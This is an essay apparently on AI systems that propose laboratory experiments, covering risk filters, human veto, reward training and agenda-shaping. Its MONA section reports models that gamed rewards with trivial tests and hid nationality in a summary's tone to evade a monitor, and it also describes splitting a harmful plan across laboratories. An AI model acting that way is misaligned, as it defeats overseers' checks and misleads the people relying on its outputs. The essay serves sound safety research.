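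### A harmful plan in harmless pieces

Over several months, a system could suggest that one laboratory find out which mutations help bacteria expel a new antibiotic, that another measure how those mutations affect growth, and that a third check whether they spread between species. Each is an ordinary question in resistance research, but together the answers might help someone produce an infection that doctors can't treat. Each laboratory would see only its own part of the plan, whether a malicious user had split it up on purpose or the system had acquired a harmful goal.

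Screening proposals one at a time can miss a risk that builds up across many of them. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the odds of harm by more than a set amount. They acknowledge that many answers could each pass the filter and still add up to a serious risk.

For example, suppose a filter allows any proposal that raises the chance of a disaster by up to 10%, and that chance starts at one in a million. If a hundred proposals each use the full allowance and their effects multiply, the chance rises by a factor of 1.1 to the power of 100, or almost 14,000, to about 1.4%. To keep the total increase below tenfold, the filter could let each proposal raise the chance by only about 2.3%.

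Bengio and colleagues suggest capping the total risk of a series of answers, which would require evidence of how the separate risks combine. A laboratory could more simply ask one person to read the whole project record every few months, including the rejected proposals. That person could catch a plan that stays within one laboratory. A plan spread across several institutions would be visible only to the provider, or to a body that the institutions allow to see all their requests.

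### Why a shortlist is easy to stop

In all five cases, people have a large advantage because no experiment happens until someone runs it. A laboratory that doubts a proposal can put off the experiment for a month, without having to find the system, persuade it or switch it off.

If an AI system can only propose experiments, people can review each proposal before anyone acts on it. An agent that can run code, send messages or use the internet without approval may finish an action before anyone has looked at it. People then have to investigate what happened and undo what they can.

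Delaying a decision is safe only if doing nothing in the meantime is safe. Bengio and colleagues explicitly assume this in their 2026 paper, where they treat withholding an answer as the cautious choice. The assumption holds for most early laboratory work, but it may fail in a hospital trial, where stopping a drug halfway through treatment can be as harmful as continuing it.

### What a real veto needs

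The power to veto a proposed experiment does little good if the person who holds it always approves. To use it well, that person needs to understand the proposal, have time to review it, have an alternative, and be willing to refuse.

Understanding a proposal means being able to explain, without consulting the system, what would make it fail. A reviewer who can only repeat the system's rationale isn't checking it. Reviewers also need time, because someone who receives thirty proposals a day and has other work will end up approving proposals after reading only their titles. They also need an alternative, such as a human proposal that is ready to run. Without one, refusing leaves the equipment idle, which is hard to defend to whoever pays for it.

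Willingness is the hardest condition to judge from outside, and experiments in medicine suggest that people often lack it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists graded about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced also did much worse with wrong suggestions, though their accuracy fell less, from 82% to 46%.

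Training people to use AI may not be enough for them to catch its mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. All could consult ChatGPT's suggestions while they diagnosed six written cases. For half the doctors, the suggestions contained planted errors in three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73% on average, against 85% for the others.

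Neither study involved research proposals. Scientists choosing an experiment usually have more time than doctors in a timed test, which should help them catch mistakes. But they may find it harder to notice bad advice, because nobody yet knows the answer to a research question, whereas a radiologist knows what a correct answer looks like.

A laboratory can measure how often its reviewers reject bad proposals. The coordinator could add ten deliberately flawed proposals to the list over a year, such as a drug that is toxic at the suggested dose, and count how many the reviewers reject. Nobody should run the ones they approve. If the reviewers catch all ten, the true miss rate could still be as high as 26% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval). If they catch only four, the laboratory can't rely on them to stop bad experiments. It also helps if approving a proposal takes as much paperwork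 as refusing it.

### What a system learns from eventual results

Even an attentive reviewer may miss an experiment that the system left out or a plan that it split into pieces, so it matters whether the system has any tendency to do either. That tendency depends partly on its training.

Reinforcement learning trains a system by letting it try actions and making it more likely to repeat those that earn the most reward. In its ordinary form, it also credits an action for rewards that arrive later. This helps the system learn to plan, but it can also teach it to take actions that set up later rewards it shouldn't get.

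Suppose a developer rewards an AI system for every hit that a laboratory reports. The system first proposes an assay, then drugs to test in it. A fair assay produces one hit, while a lenient one, which ends so early that slow growth looks like no growth, produces four. Ordinary training credits the choice of assay with all the hits that follow, so after enough rounds the system will propose lenient assays. This can happen without any intent to deceive, and without any single proposal looking suspicious.

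Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a remedy. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. The system learns only from the reward for its current step, and an overseer supplies the foresight by judging how useful that step is likely to be. The two training goals are:

Ordinary training: reward for this step + expected rewards for later steps

MONA: reward for this step + the overseer's approval of this step

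In the assay example, an overseer might give the fair assay eight points out of ten and the lenient one five, before anyone tests a drug. The four later hits add nothing to the score, so the system learns to propose the fair assay. This works even if the overseer doesn't recognise the lenient assay as a trick, as long as it doesn't look better to them than the fair one.

### Three tests of MONA

The Google DeepMind team compared ordinary training with MONA in three artificial settings, using the same reward rules for both. In the first, a small language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. It earned rewards for correct tests, but nobody checked whether they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests and code that passed them. This earned high rewards, but the code did badly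 on a separate set of proper tests. The model trained with MONA earned lower rewards but wrote better code.

In the second setting, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it after seeing only the rewritten version. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Farquhar and colleagues had built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70% of the time. The model with ordinary training learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summary, describing a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and an identical English teacher's as worrying. The monitor did not detect this. When the researchers changed the nationality on the forms, the model's accuracy fell sharply, which showed that it was using the hidden signal. The MONA model scored about as well as anyone could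 without knowing the nationality, and changing it made no difference.

The researchers once accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, but the model still hid the information in its tone. They suspect the model was reluctant to mention nationality even before training. The monitor may therefore have done less to cause the hidden code than the experiment's set-up suggests.

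The third setting was a simple grid on which an agent earned a point for each box it pushed into a hole. A camera ended the game once it detected a box going in. An agent that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box and scored with both. The MONA agent scored with one box, as intended.

These results support the narrow claim that MONA removes the incentive for multi-step tricks. They are weaker evidence about large systems on long projects, because the language models tested took only two steps per task and are far behind current ones. Single-step tricks remain possible, so a MONA system could still learn to write proposals that flatter the overseer.

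The method also fails if the approval depends on results. In another loan experiment, the researchers passed each summary to a fixed copy of the model and based the approval on the resulting decision. The summaries began to carry information about nationality again. The overseer of a system that proposes experiments therefore has to rate each proposal before the experiment and leave the rating unchanged afterwards.

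That rule is hard to accept in science, where results are supposed to overrule opinions. Si and colleagues found that experts' ratings of ideas on paper poorly predicted how the ideas turned out, so a system that learns only from such ratings would also learn the experts' mistakes. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA may reduce performance. They doubt it could have learned a move like the one that surprised experts in AlphaGo's 2016 match against Lee Sedol, since no overseer would have approved it in advance. In January 2025, they thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time and recommended closer monitoring first. They also warned that a capable system trained against a monitor may learn to hide unwanted behaviour instead of giving it up.

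### Scientist AI

Developers could also use results to teach a system what is true, without rewarding it for bringing those results about. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, bases Scientist AI on this distinction. He said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that safety would follow if developers could build honesty into AI.

Scientist AI has one part that generates theories that could explain the available data, and another that uses those theories to estimate the probability that a statement is true. It would treat "a paper claims that this drug blocks the pumps" and "this drug blocks the pumps" as separate statements. The paper proves the first statement but is only evidence for the second. This should stop the system from repeating a claim merely because many people have made it.

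When suggesting experiments, the system Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025 would favour those with a high expected information gain, a measure of how much a result is likely to reduce uncertainty about the competing theories. People would run the experiments and add the results to the data.

Suppose the blood-pressure drug either blocks the pumps or damages the bacterial membrane, and the two theories are equally likely. Both predict a 90% chance that the drug helps the antibiotic against the ordinary strain, so testing that strain can't separate them, and the expected information gain is zero. On a strain without pumps, the pump theory predicts only a 10% chance that the drug helps, while the membrane theory still predicts 90%. Testing this strain would reduce the uncertainty between the theories from 1 bit to 0.47 bits on average, an expected gain of 0.53 bits. If the drug doesn't help,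 the probability of the pump theory rises from 50% to 90%.

The system would learn to estimate an experiment's information gain from simulated outcomes. It would pick a candidate experiment, assume that one of its theories is true, and generate the result that theory predicts. Real laboratory results would never be used to reward its proposals. A separate filter would estimate the risk of harm and remove dangerous proposals. Information gain isn't the same as practical value, so people would still have to choose between an experiment that teaches them more and one that is more likely to find a drug.

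### LawZero's safety case

In July 2026, LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio leads as scientific director, announced a formal argument that such a predictor would be safe. The central idea in LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) is that training never rewards the system for what its answers cause in the world. The full argument is in the paper that describes the risk filter.

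Here, a predictor is dangerous if it would raise the risk of a specified harm above a set limit even with the filter in place. To do that, it would have to underestimate the danger repeatedly and in a coordinated way. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that seriously harms 100 users, which might take 100 wrong safety judgements per user, or 10,000 in total. If one predictor in a hundred made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the fraction making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

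They then prove that the probability of training a dangerous predictor is at most the product of two numbers. The first is the largest share of dangerous predictors, before training, in any group of predictors that fit the training data about equally well. The second is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. If the share were one in a billion and training could multiply it by at most a thousand, the probability would be at most one in a million.

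The proof is short, so the argument depends on whether both numbers are really small. It needs several assumptions:

- Nobody has chosen the data or the system's starting beliefs to steer it towards harm.
- Training never uses the consequences of the system's own answers as a signal.
- Dangerous predictors are very rare among predictors that fit the data equally well.
- Training doesn't happen to favour the dangerous ones for some unrelated reason.
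- Even a perfectly honest predictor, with its filter, would keep the total risk from a long series of answers below the limit.

The third and fourth assumptions are the hardest to check. Bengio and colleagues admit that nobody can calculate either number directly. Researchers could train many predictors and search for dangerous ones, which might refute the assumptions but couldn't prove them. The chatbot figure is also much too reassuring if mistakes have a common cause. A predictor with one false belief about depression could make all 10,000 mistakes at once. Bengio and colleagues say that their proof doesn't assume mistakes are independent and doesn't cover harm from honest errors, but that harm would be just as bad for users.

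The system isn't ready to use. The safety case sets out what the step that separates claims from facts must achieve but doesn't include a finished method. LawZero says the argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes or larger agents that include the predictor.

For a laboratory, the argument mainly addresses harmful plans that the system itself produces. A malicious user could still split up a dangerous project. An honest system might also fail to mention some useful experiments. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio accepts that such a system may withhold knowledge but argues that it won't lie.

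### People as the system's hands

One objection to any system that only gives advice is that it can still act through the people who follow its advice. In *Thinking Inside the Box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) discuss oracle AIs, which act on the world only by answering questions. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be risky, since a system with its own goals could choose answers that manipulate its users.

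In the same year, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for what he called tool AI in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*. A tool works out the best action and shows it to a person, as a map program suggests a route without driving the car, whereas an agent also carries the action out. Co-Scientist fits the description of a tool well. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute Karnofsky was criticising, objected in his *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* that people may be unable to check a plan from a far more capable system, and that a readable summary may omit the most important consequence. Over-trust strengthens his objection, because people may fail to check even advice they could understand.

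In *Good and Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017), Armstrong and O'Rorke suggested two designs that would reduce the danger. In one, the system can only choose from a short list that people have written. A laboratory could do this now by having the system rank proposals written by the lab's members, which would limit the system's influence but also its usefulness as a source of ideas. In the other, the system answers as if nobody will read the answer, so it has no reason to influence the reader.

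The 2025 Scientist AI proposal uses the same idea to deal with self-fulfilling predictions. If a system predicts that a drug will fail, a laboratory may drop it, but if the system predicts success, the laboratory may invest enough to make the drug work. Either prediction could come true, so the system would in effect be choosing the outcome. Asking the system what would happen if nobody saw its prediction removes that choice. In the 2026 safety case, ordinary code outside the predictor chooses between such predictions, using rules that people can inspect.

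These are good replies to the worry that a system might deliberately exploit its influence, but they don't remove that influence. If a laboratory runs whatever experiment the system ranks first, it will also run the ones an honest system ranks first by mistake.

### Is choosing an experiment already a goal?

Another objection is that a system must want information to look for informative experiments. A system that valued information enough might try to get it in harmful ways, for example by proposing an experiment that tampers with the instrument so that the results look more decisive.

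The 2025 proposal would exclude such tampering from the experiments the system may consider. In the safety case, Bengio and colleagues reply more generally that the goal can be kept outside the predictor, in code that people can read or in people's own decisions. The goal still exists, but people can inspect and change it more easily. A laboratory that thinks the rule for scoring experiments is wrong, for example, can edit the rule instead of retraining a model.

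Critics also argue that a system can't learn what causes what by reading alone, because correlations in existing data often have several explanations. People can supply the missing evidence by running experiments. The safety case allows those results to enter a larger dataset for a later round of training, as long as the training doesn't reward the system for the effects of its earlier answers. A developer under pressure to improve the hit rate could easily blur the difference between training on the results and rewarding the system for them.

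Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours, notes that critics expect Scientist AI to arrive too late to matter, because the most capable systems are advancing quickly and are expensive to match. The main commercial objection used to be that customers want agents. Bengio now believes his team can turn the predictor into an agent while keeping its safety guarantees, but the published safety case doesn't cover that step.

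In his 2025 proposal, he warns that a predictor without goals can become part of an agent if someone repeatedly asks it what to do next, follows its answer, and feeds back the results. Laboratories that use AI to propose experiments already work in much this way. Even if the system keeps no memory between runs, the uploaded project history can serve as one.

A laboratory using such a system differs from an agent because people make real choices between rounds. If they approve every proposal and upload every result, little of that difference remains. The laboratory can restore some of it by writing a new research goal at the start of each round, summarising the results itself, and occasionally running an experiment that the system didn't suggest.

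## How the proposing system shapes what gets studied

A laboratory that can refuse any proposal still has to choose among the options it has. Whoever decides which options people see therefore influences what gets studied, and this influence is called agenda-shaping power. A proposing system has some of this power even if it is honest, accepts correction and never runs an experiment. The standard account of how this power works comes from research on school budgets in the 1970s.

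### An offer the laboratory can only accept or refuse

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) examines places where officials propose a level of public spending and voters can only accept or reject it. If voters reject it, spending goes to a fallback level set in advance by law. Officials who want as much money as possible will propose the largest budget that a majority still prefers to the fallback, so a worse fallback lets them ask for more. In Oregon, a school district's fallback depended on what it had spent in 1916, and in many districts it was zero, so the school board could offer voters a choice between a large budget and none.

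The same reasoning applies to the laboratory with the resistant bacteria. Suppose a line represents everything it could study next. Negative numbers stand for practical work, such as screening existing drugs, and positive numbers for basic research, such as how the pumps evolved. The laboratory most wants a mixture, at 0. Its current plan, left over from an old grant, is basic research at 10. It judges options by their distance from 0 and accepts any offer at least as close as its current plan, so it will accept anything from −10 to 10.

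If the proposer's preferred option is −8, a large drug screen with hardly any basic research, it proposes exactly that and the laboratory accepts. The laboratory gains only 2 of a possible 10 points. The table shows how the result changes when the laboratory has a better alternative.

| Laboratory's best alternative | Offers it will accept | Best result for a proposer who prefers −8 |
|---|---|---|
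| Its current plan, at 10 | −10 to 10 | −8 |
| An idea of its own, at 4 | −4 to 4 | −4 |
| A rival proposer's offer, at 3 | −3 to 3 | −3 |
| A rival proposer's offer, at −7 | −7 to 7 | −7 |

When a laboratory has its own idea for an experiment, the proposing system has half as much influence over what gets studied, even if the laboratory never runs that experiment. The laboratory only has to be willing to run it if the system proposes something worse.

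A rival offer at 3 does slightly better. The two proposers lean in opposite directions, so if both could keep revising their offers, each would move towards 0 to beat the other. A rival at −7 barely helps, since neither proposer has any reason to move closer to what the laboratory wants. Romer and Rosenthal ended by asking, without answering, whether competition among proposers would deliver what the typical voter prefers or leave the proposers with some of their power.

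*A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) offers some support from outside school budgets. It reports that, in some range of circumstances, controlling the agenda alone seems to be enough to control what a group decides, though nobody then knew how wide that range was.

A shortlist constrains people less because it contains many proposals, and they can ignore all of them. But thirty proposals help only if they differ. If every one lies between −12 and −7, the best the laboratory can do from the list is −7. The model also applies when the proposer has no preferences. A system that overrates drug screens because it has processed many papers about them would produce the same list as one built to promote drug screens.

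The model also assumes that the laboratory can tell how far each proposal is from 0. In practice, the laboratory may accept a proposal at −11 because its summary makes it look like −6, and end up worse off than with its old plan.

### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Shareholders, for example, have formal authority over a company's board but often have little control over what it does. A boss can always overrule a subordinate, but if she knows much less than he does about the options and her aims are reasonably close to his, her best move is to approve whatever he suggests, because her own guess would probably be worse.

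In their model, the boss's expected benefit, before subtracting the effort she spends on checking, is:

E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B

Here E is the chance that she learns the merits of the options herself, e is the chance that the subordinate does, and B is the value of her best option. α is the average share of B that she gets from the option he likes best.

Suppose the head of a laboratory works out the merits of the possible experiments herself 20% of the time, while the system does so 90% of the time. When she knows the merits, she runs her best experiment, which is worth 100 points to her. Otherwise, she accepts the system's top-ranked experiment if it has worked out the merits, and that experiment is worth 60 points to her on average. Her expected benefit is 20 + 0.8 × 0.9 × 60, or about 63 points. The system's choice goes ahead 72% of the time, although she can always refuse it. If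 she checked thoroughly enough to learn the merits half the time, the system's choice would go ahead 45% of the time and her expected benefit would rise to 77 points. Whether the extra checking is worthwhile depends on how much time and effort it takes.

Aghion and Tirole list several conditions that shift real authority to subordinates, including urgent decisions and bosses with too much to supervise. Both are common in laboratories that use proposing systems, and both reduce the time available to exercise a real veto.

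Close supervision makes human subordinates put less effort into finding good projects, because they expect to be overruled. This is the main reason Aghion and Tirole give for letting subordinates decide. That reason hardly applies to a proposing system, which generates just as many hypotheses after a hundred rejections as before. A laboratory can therefore check such a system more strictly than it would check a good postdoc.

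It is hard to tell from outside whether a person or an AI system really decided what to study. Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, point out that nobody can observe whether a person "chose" a hypothesis that an AI system had already ranked first. The person signs the same approval form whether they weighed the alternatives or simply accepted the ranking.

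### Bits of narrowing in the leukaemia study

One rough way to compare the system's influence with people's is to measure in bits how much each narrowed the options. Each bit halves the number of options, so going from 32 to 16 takes one bit and going from 32 to 1 takes five.

For their leukaemia work, Gottweis and colleagues started from a list of 2,300 approved drugs. The system's ranking narrowed the list to thirty, and oncologists picked five of those to test.

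- System: log₂(2,300 / 30) ≈ 6.3 bits
- Experts: log₂(30 / 5) ≈ 2.6 bits

By this count, the system did about 70% of the narrowing, even though the study's experts had the final say over every drug. The figure is useful evidence against the idea that whoever makes the final choice does most of the selecting, but it has serious limits.

The result depends on the starting list, which is partly arbitrary. The study covered 34 types of cancer, so a list of every drug-cancer pair would have had 78,200 entries, and a system that also picked the disease would have contributed 11.3 bits. The measure also treats all options as equally serious candidates. If oncologists would only ever consider 230 of the 2,300 drugs for leukaemia, a simple filter could have removed the other 2,070, which would account for 3.3 of the system's 6.3 bits. The remaining 2.9 bits would be close to the experts' share.

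Bits also don't measure the direction or quality of a selection. Picking thirty drugs at random would score 6.3 bits too. Nor can bits cleanly divide the credit between the system and the experts, because the experts guided the system during this round, and its ranking and reasons may have influenced which five drugs they chose.

A better measure would be how many of the five drugs the oncologists would have tested without the system. Doctors had already tried two of the three hits in leukaemia patients, so the oncologists may well have tested at least one of the five anyway. To find out, the team would have had to write down its own choices before seeing the list. Without that record, 6.3 bits is closer to an upper limit on the system's influence than an estimate of it.

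### Do AI systems explore less than people?

The largest test so far suggests that AI systems propose a narrower range of ideas than scientists do. This makes their influence matter more, because laboratories have less room to choose ideas that fit their own preferences.

Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, generated 219,655 research ideas in 155 areas of science, from pancreatic cancer treatment to offshore wind power. For each idea, they gave an AI agent five related papers from 2020 or later. They tried five ways of organising the agent, including a tournament modelled on Co-Scientist's. They also tried five language models, four fairly small open ones and OpenAI's GPT-5.4. All but the simplest agent could search for more papers, but only those available when the five starting papers came out.

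Tang and Yang then used a program to measure how far apart any two ideas were in meaning. They compared the AI ideas with human papers from the same areas and with later papers that cited at least one of the five starting papers.

| Measure | AI ideas | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance between ideas in the same area | 0.554 | 0.599 |
| Distance from the five starting papers | 0.322 | 0.410 |
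| Share of the field's most common keywords in the following year that the ideas covered | 28.5% | 36.5% |
| Citation score | 0.387 | 0.492 |

The first difference is small, about 7.5%, but it appeared in all of the 12 fields except mathematics. Part of it could come from style, because language models tend to phrase things alike, and a program that compares texts may count similar phrasing as similar content.

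The second comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents because they were asked to build on the papers they received, whereas a scientist may cite a paper for one laboratory technique while studying something quite different. The citation scores deserve the least weight. Unpublished ideas have no citations, so Tang and Yang gave each one the average score of the twenty most similar human papers. When they tested this method on real papers, its estimates had a correlation of only 0.155 with the papers' actual scores.

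Telling the agents to be original did not stop their ideas from clustering. Every agent was asked for novel ideas, and one was told to make them "very innovative and unlike anything seen before". That agent's ideas were almost as far from the starting papers as the human ones (0.382 against 0.410), but they were also more alike than any other agent's, so it had moved away from the literature in much the same direction each time. Using a stronger model didn't help either, as GPT-5.4's ideas were more tightly clustered than any other model's, at 0.518 against 0.585 for the matching human papers.

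Tang and Yang also had a language model classify what was new in each idea. About 90% of the ideas contained a method absent from the starting papers, but only 10.5% contained a new question. A laboratory that takes its agenda from such a system can expect many new methods for problems it already knows about.

These agents worked alone, so the study doesn't show what happens when scientists use their ideas. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) cites experiments in which people did use language models. In one, ChatGPT made individual writers' stories more creative but made the stories more similar to one another. In another, people who brainstormed with a language model produced less varied ideas than people without one. The paper also cites work suggesting that language models can increase variety if people use them differently.

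Each writer in the first experiment had good reason to be pleased with the help. *Autonomous Research Agents* explains that this makes the problem easy to miss, because a score that rates one idea at a time can't show whether the ideas as a group are becoming less varied. A thousand proposals may each look new compared with the published literature and still be variations on a few templates.

### Where the skew comes from

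Some of the skew comes from the training data. Scientists publish positive results more readily than null ones, and a model can learn only from what people wrote up. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* suggests this as the simplest explanation for the shortage of no-effect hypotheses among AI proposals. Suppose 25 laboratories have tried to block bacterial pumps with blood-pressure drugs, and only the ten that succeeded published their results. The true success rate is 40%, but a system that reads everything available will find only the ten successes. It will then propose more such drugs instead of studies that might correct the record.

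AI ideas may also cluster because models are trained on much the same large body of knowledge. *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building* (2026) compared the theories that people and language models produced. The human theories were sparse at the centre, with a long tail of unusual ideas, while the AI theories clustered together with few outliers. The paper cautions that an unusual theory isn't necessarily valuable. Most unusual theories are probably wrong, but only a few need to succeed for a field to benefit.

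User instructions also shape what gets proposed, and small changes in wording may matter a great deal. Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, built an agent that chooses its own questions and then carries out the studies on a laptop. The agent does much more than propose experiments, but the same influences affect its choice of questions. When the instructions set the field as computer science, the agent kept proposing studies of computer systems. In one run, 7 of its 15 candidate questions concerned compression, storage or caching, topics that resembled the limits the instructions had placed on the run itself.

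Fujimura then removed the field and added a sentence inviting research on societal problems using open data. With the same model, 14 of the next 15 candidates concerned society, and the topic of the chosen study changed from computer caches to pollutants in drinking water. The comparison was not controlled, because the new version also told the agent not to take topics from its resource limits and named a different readership. The whole change therefore can't be attributed to the added sentence. Even so, one loose phrase in a laboratory's research goal may shape thirty proposals.

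Five later runs with the same instructions produced 77 candidate questions in nine fields, from health to cultural heritage, but the studies the agent chose were less varied. AlphaEarth, a set of satellite-image summaries, appeared among the possible starting points in all five runs and in four of the five chosen studies. Fujimura attributes this partly to the rule that each study must use recent technology with public data and publicly checkable answers, which few resources satisfy. A biomedical laboratory that tells a system to propose only experiments on commercially available cell lines would unintentionally narrow the proposals in a similar way.

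In each run, a second model criticised the agent's top five candidates. It made 21 to 26 points each time and often improved the study's design, but it never changed which question the agent chose. This is limited evidence that criticism doesn't affect the choice, because the instructions barred the agent from using the critic's rankings as a reason to accept or drop a candidate.

Instructions can also come from a government. Jeannot, a researcher at the French computing institute Inria, argues in *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) that national AI-science programmes fix the scientific agenda. His main example is the Genesis Mission, which the US Department of Energy announced in late 2025. It aims to double scientific productivity in ten years by linking supercomputers, AI systems and the department's national laboratories. Its priorities include energy, materials, biotechnology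 and nuclear security but not climate science, an omission Jeannot argues was deliberate.

The omission is a political choice that a government could also make with ordinary grants. Jeannot's more distinctive claim is that once such a system becomes the main way of doing science, research outside its priorities will be slower, less visible and harder to fund. On the line, a laboratory's own idea at 4 stops being a real alternative if only projects on the programme's list can get computing time. The laboratory's only alternative is then its old plan at 10, so the programme can pull it much further. The argument rests on how institutions behave, and nobody has yet measured the effect.

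Deliberate steering happens when whoever controls a system, or a system with aims of its own, chooses proposals to move research towards goals the laboratory hasn't set. Heidari and Mohseni note that a system's accuracy doesn't guarantee that it pursues its users' goals.

### Testing the counter-measures against the model

Asking a second system for proposals is the easiest remedy, but in the model it works well only if the two systems lean in different directions. Tang and Yang's figures suggest that they usually lean much the same way. The average distance between ideas was 0.554 within one kind of agent, 0.572 between different kinds, and 0.599 among human papers. Adding a second kind of agent therefore closed about two-fifths of the gap between a single kind and human papers. Changing the language model gave almost the same distance, 0.570.

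Using a model from a different company may not help much either, because *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* found no evidence that models from the same company propose more similar ideas than models from different ones. King recommends varying the datasets, starting assumptions and search methods. For the resistant bacteria, a laboratory could pair a language model with a program that ranks drugs only by how well their shapes fit the pump. The program would make many mistakes, but they wouldn't come from training on the same papers.

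Writing human proposals first is equivalent to having the idea at 4 in the model. It reduces the system's influence the most for the least money, and it doesn't depend on the system's cooperation. The order matters because people who see an answer first tend to stay close to it. Heidari and Mohseni cite this effect, called anchoring, as a reason to form one's own view before consulting AI. The proposals must also be real alternatives. One costed experiment with its materials already in the freezer is more useful than ten titles, because a proposal that nobody would run leaves the laboratory's fallback at 10 and the system with as much influence as before.

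A laboratory can test the system's ranking by drawing at random from the proposals below the cut. Suppose the laboratory's ideal hypothesis is at 0 on a scale, the system's pool is spread evenly from −12 to −2, and its top proposal is at −8. If the laboratory draws three proposals at random, the closest will on average be 4.5 points from its ideal, much closer than the top proposal. But no number of draws will produce a hypothesis above −2, because the pool contains none. Random draws reduce the effect of the system's ranking, but the system still determines which hypotheses are in the pool.

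Random draws work better when the options come from outside the system's proposals. The leukaemia team could have drawn a few drugs from the 2,270 on its starting list that never reached the oncologists. Many would have been hopeless, such as ordinary antacids, so it would have been sensible to remove the obvious failures first. That filter needs care, because whoever writes it gains a little of the control over what gets studied that the draw was meant to remove.

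Auditors look for what the system never proposed. An audit comes too late to affect the current choice, but it can show which way the list leans, and the laboratory can then add ideas of its own that lean the other way. The auditor needs a reference from outside the system. One option is a small version of Tang and Yang's keyword test, in which the auditor takes the most common topics in the field's new papers each year and counts how many the previous year's proposals covered. A low score isn't alarming by itself, because the later human papers in their study covered only 36.5%. It is more useful to compare the score with that of the proposals the laboratory's own members wrote over the same period.

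The candidates the system discarded are worth auditing too. Fujimura's agent recorded why it dropped each question, and the reasons were mostly practical, such as an archive that required permission, which a person could have requested. When several good proposals fail for the same removable reason, emailing someone who can fix it may widen the agenda more than running the system again.

Heidari and Mohseni recommend that a named researcher be responsible for each question the laboratory pursues, endorse it for reasons they can state, and have real authority to reject an AI's proposals. They prefer this to rules about who had an idea first because colleagues can check whether someone is able to defend a choice in a talk or a grant interview, without an AI system present.

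In Aghion and Tirole's terms, naming a researcher moves real authority back towards people, because that researcher has a reason to learn the merits of the options. It should also reduce the risk of accepting a proposal at −11 that looked like −6. However, naming a researcher does not improve the fallback. A conscientious researcher with a current plan at 10 and an offer at −8 should accept the offer, and can honestly justify it. Answerability therefore works best in a laboratory that already has proposals of its own, because otherwise the researcher can only choose well from a poor set.

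Combining the measures makes sense because they fail in different ways. If a laboratory can adopt only one, it should write its own proposals before seeing the system's, because these can also be used for comparison in an audit and give the named researcher other experiments to choose from.

### Human agendas are skewed too

One reply is that people never explored science evenly. Funders favour some diseases, and Jeannot accepts that agencies, governments and disciplinary fashion all influence what gets studied. Heidari and Mohseni concede that scientists and funders already choose most questions with little input from the people affected. People rarely propose no-effect hypotheses either.

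The reply is right that an even spread is the wrong standard, but it answers the evidence on narrowing less well. Tang and Yang compared the AI ideas with real papers, which funding and fashion had already shaped, and the AI ideas still covered less ground. Jeannot adds that even under those pressures, thousands of researchers follow their own curiosity, and he credits this with discoveries that no plan had foreseen, such as penicillin. Different laboratories have different blind spots, so one group may find what another overlooks. If they all consult similar systems, they will share more blind spots.

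That argument concerns science as a whole, and it is weaker for a single laboratory. A group that has studied the same protein for fifteen years may find new ideas in a mainstream shortlist. Using the system could broaden the group's agenda even as the field's narrows, and the head of the group has little reason to turn down useful proposals for the sake of the field. Funders are better placed to address the collective problem, for instance by setting aside money for questions that didn't come from a proposing system.

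Heidari and Mohseni also consider an AI system that knows people's values perfectly and would choose better questions than any committee. They compare following it to announcing an election winner from a perfect forecast. The forecast may be right, but an election result has authority because people voted. On this view, if present research priorities are too narrow, that is a reason to consult more people about them. The argument is persuasive for national priorities, where the public pays and lives with the results. It is much less persuasive when a laboratory is deciding which of twelve drugs to put on a plate. Heidari and Mohseni accept that people can delegate many routine choices as long as they keep the standards and the authority to refuse.

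In this model, no offer leaves a laboratory worse off than its own fallback, as long as it can judge its options correctly. A group whose fallback is a fashionable project it never much liked, at 20 on the line, gains 12 points from an offer at −8, while a group whose fallback is at 10 gains only 2 from the same offer. The group with the weakest fallback therefore gains the most from a proposing system, but it is also the least able to hold out for something closer to what it wants.

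## What human steps cost in time

A laboratory needs time to write its own proposals, check the system's proposals and analyse the data twice. How much this slows the research depends mainly on how long the experiments take.

### Adding up one cycle

The time for one round of research has four parts:

Cycle time = proposing + review + execution + interpretation

Review time includes the wait for a person and the time they spend selecting and approving proposals. Suppose a laboratory grows cells with a drug for 21 days, and a colleague takes one day to review the proposal. If software proposes experiments and interprets results in minutes, review lengthens the cycle from 21 days to 22, or about 5%. With one incubator, the laboratory completes 16 experiments a year instead of 17.

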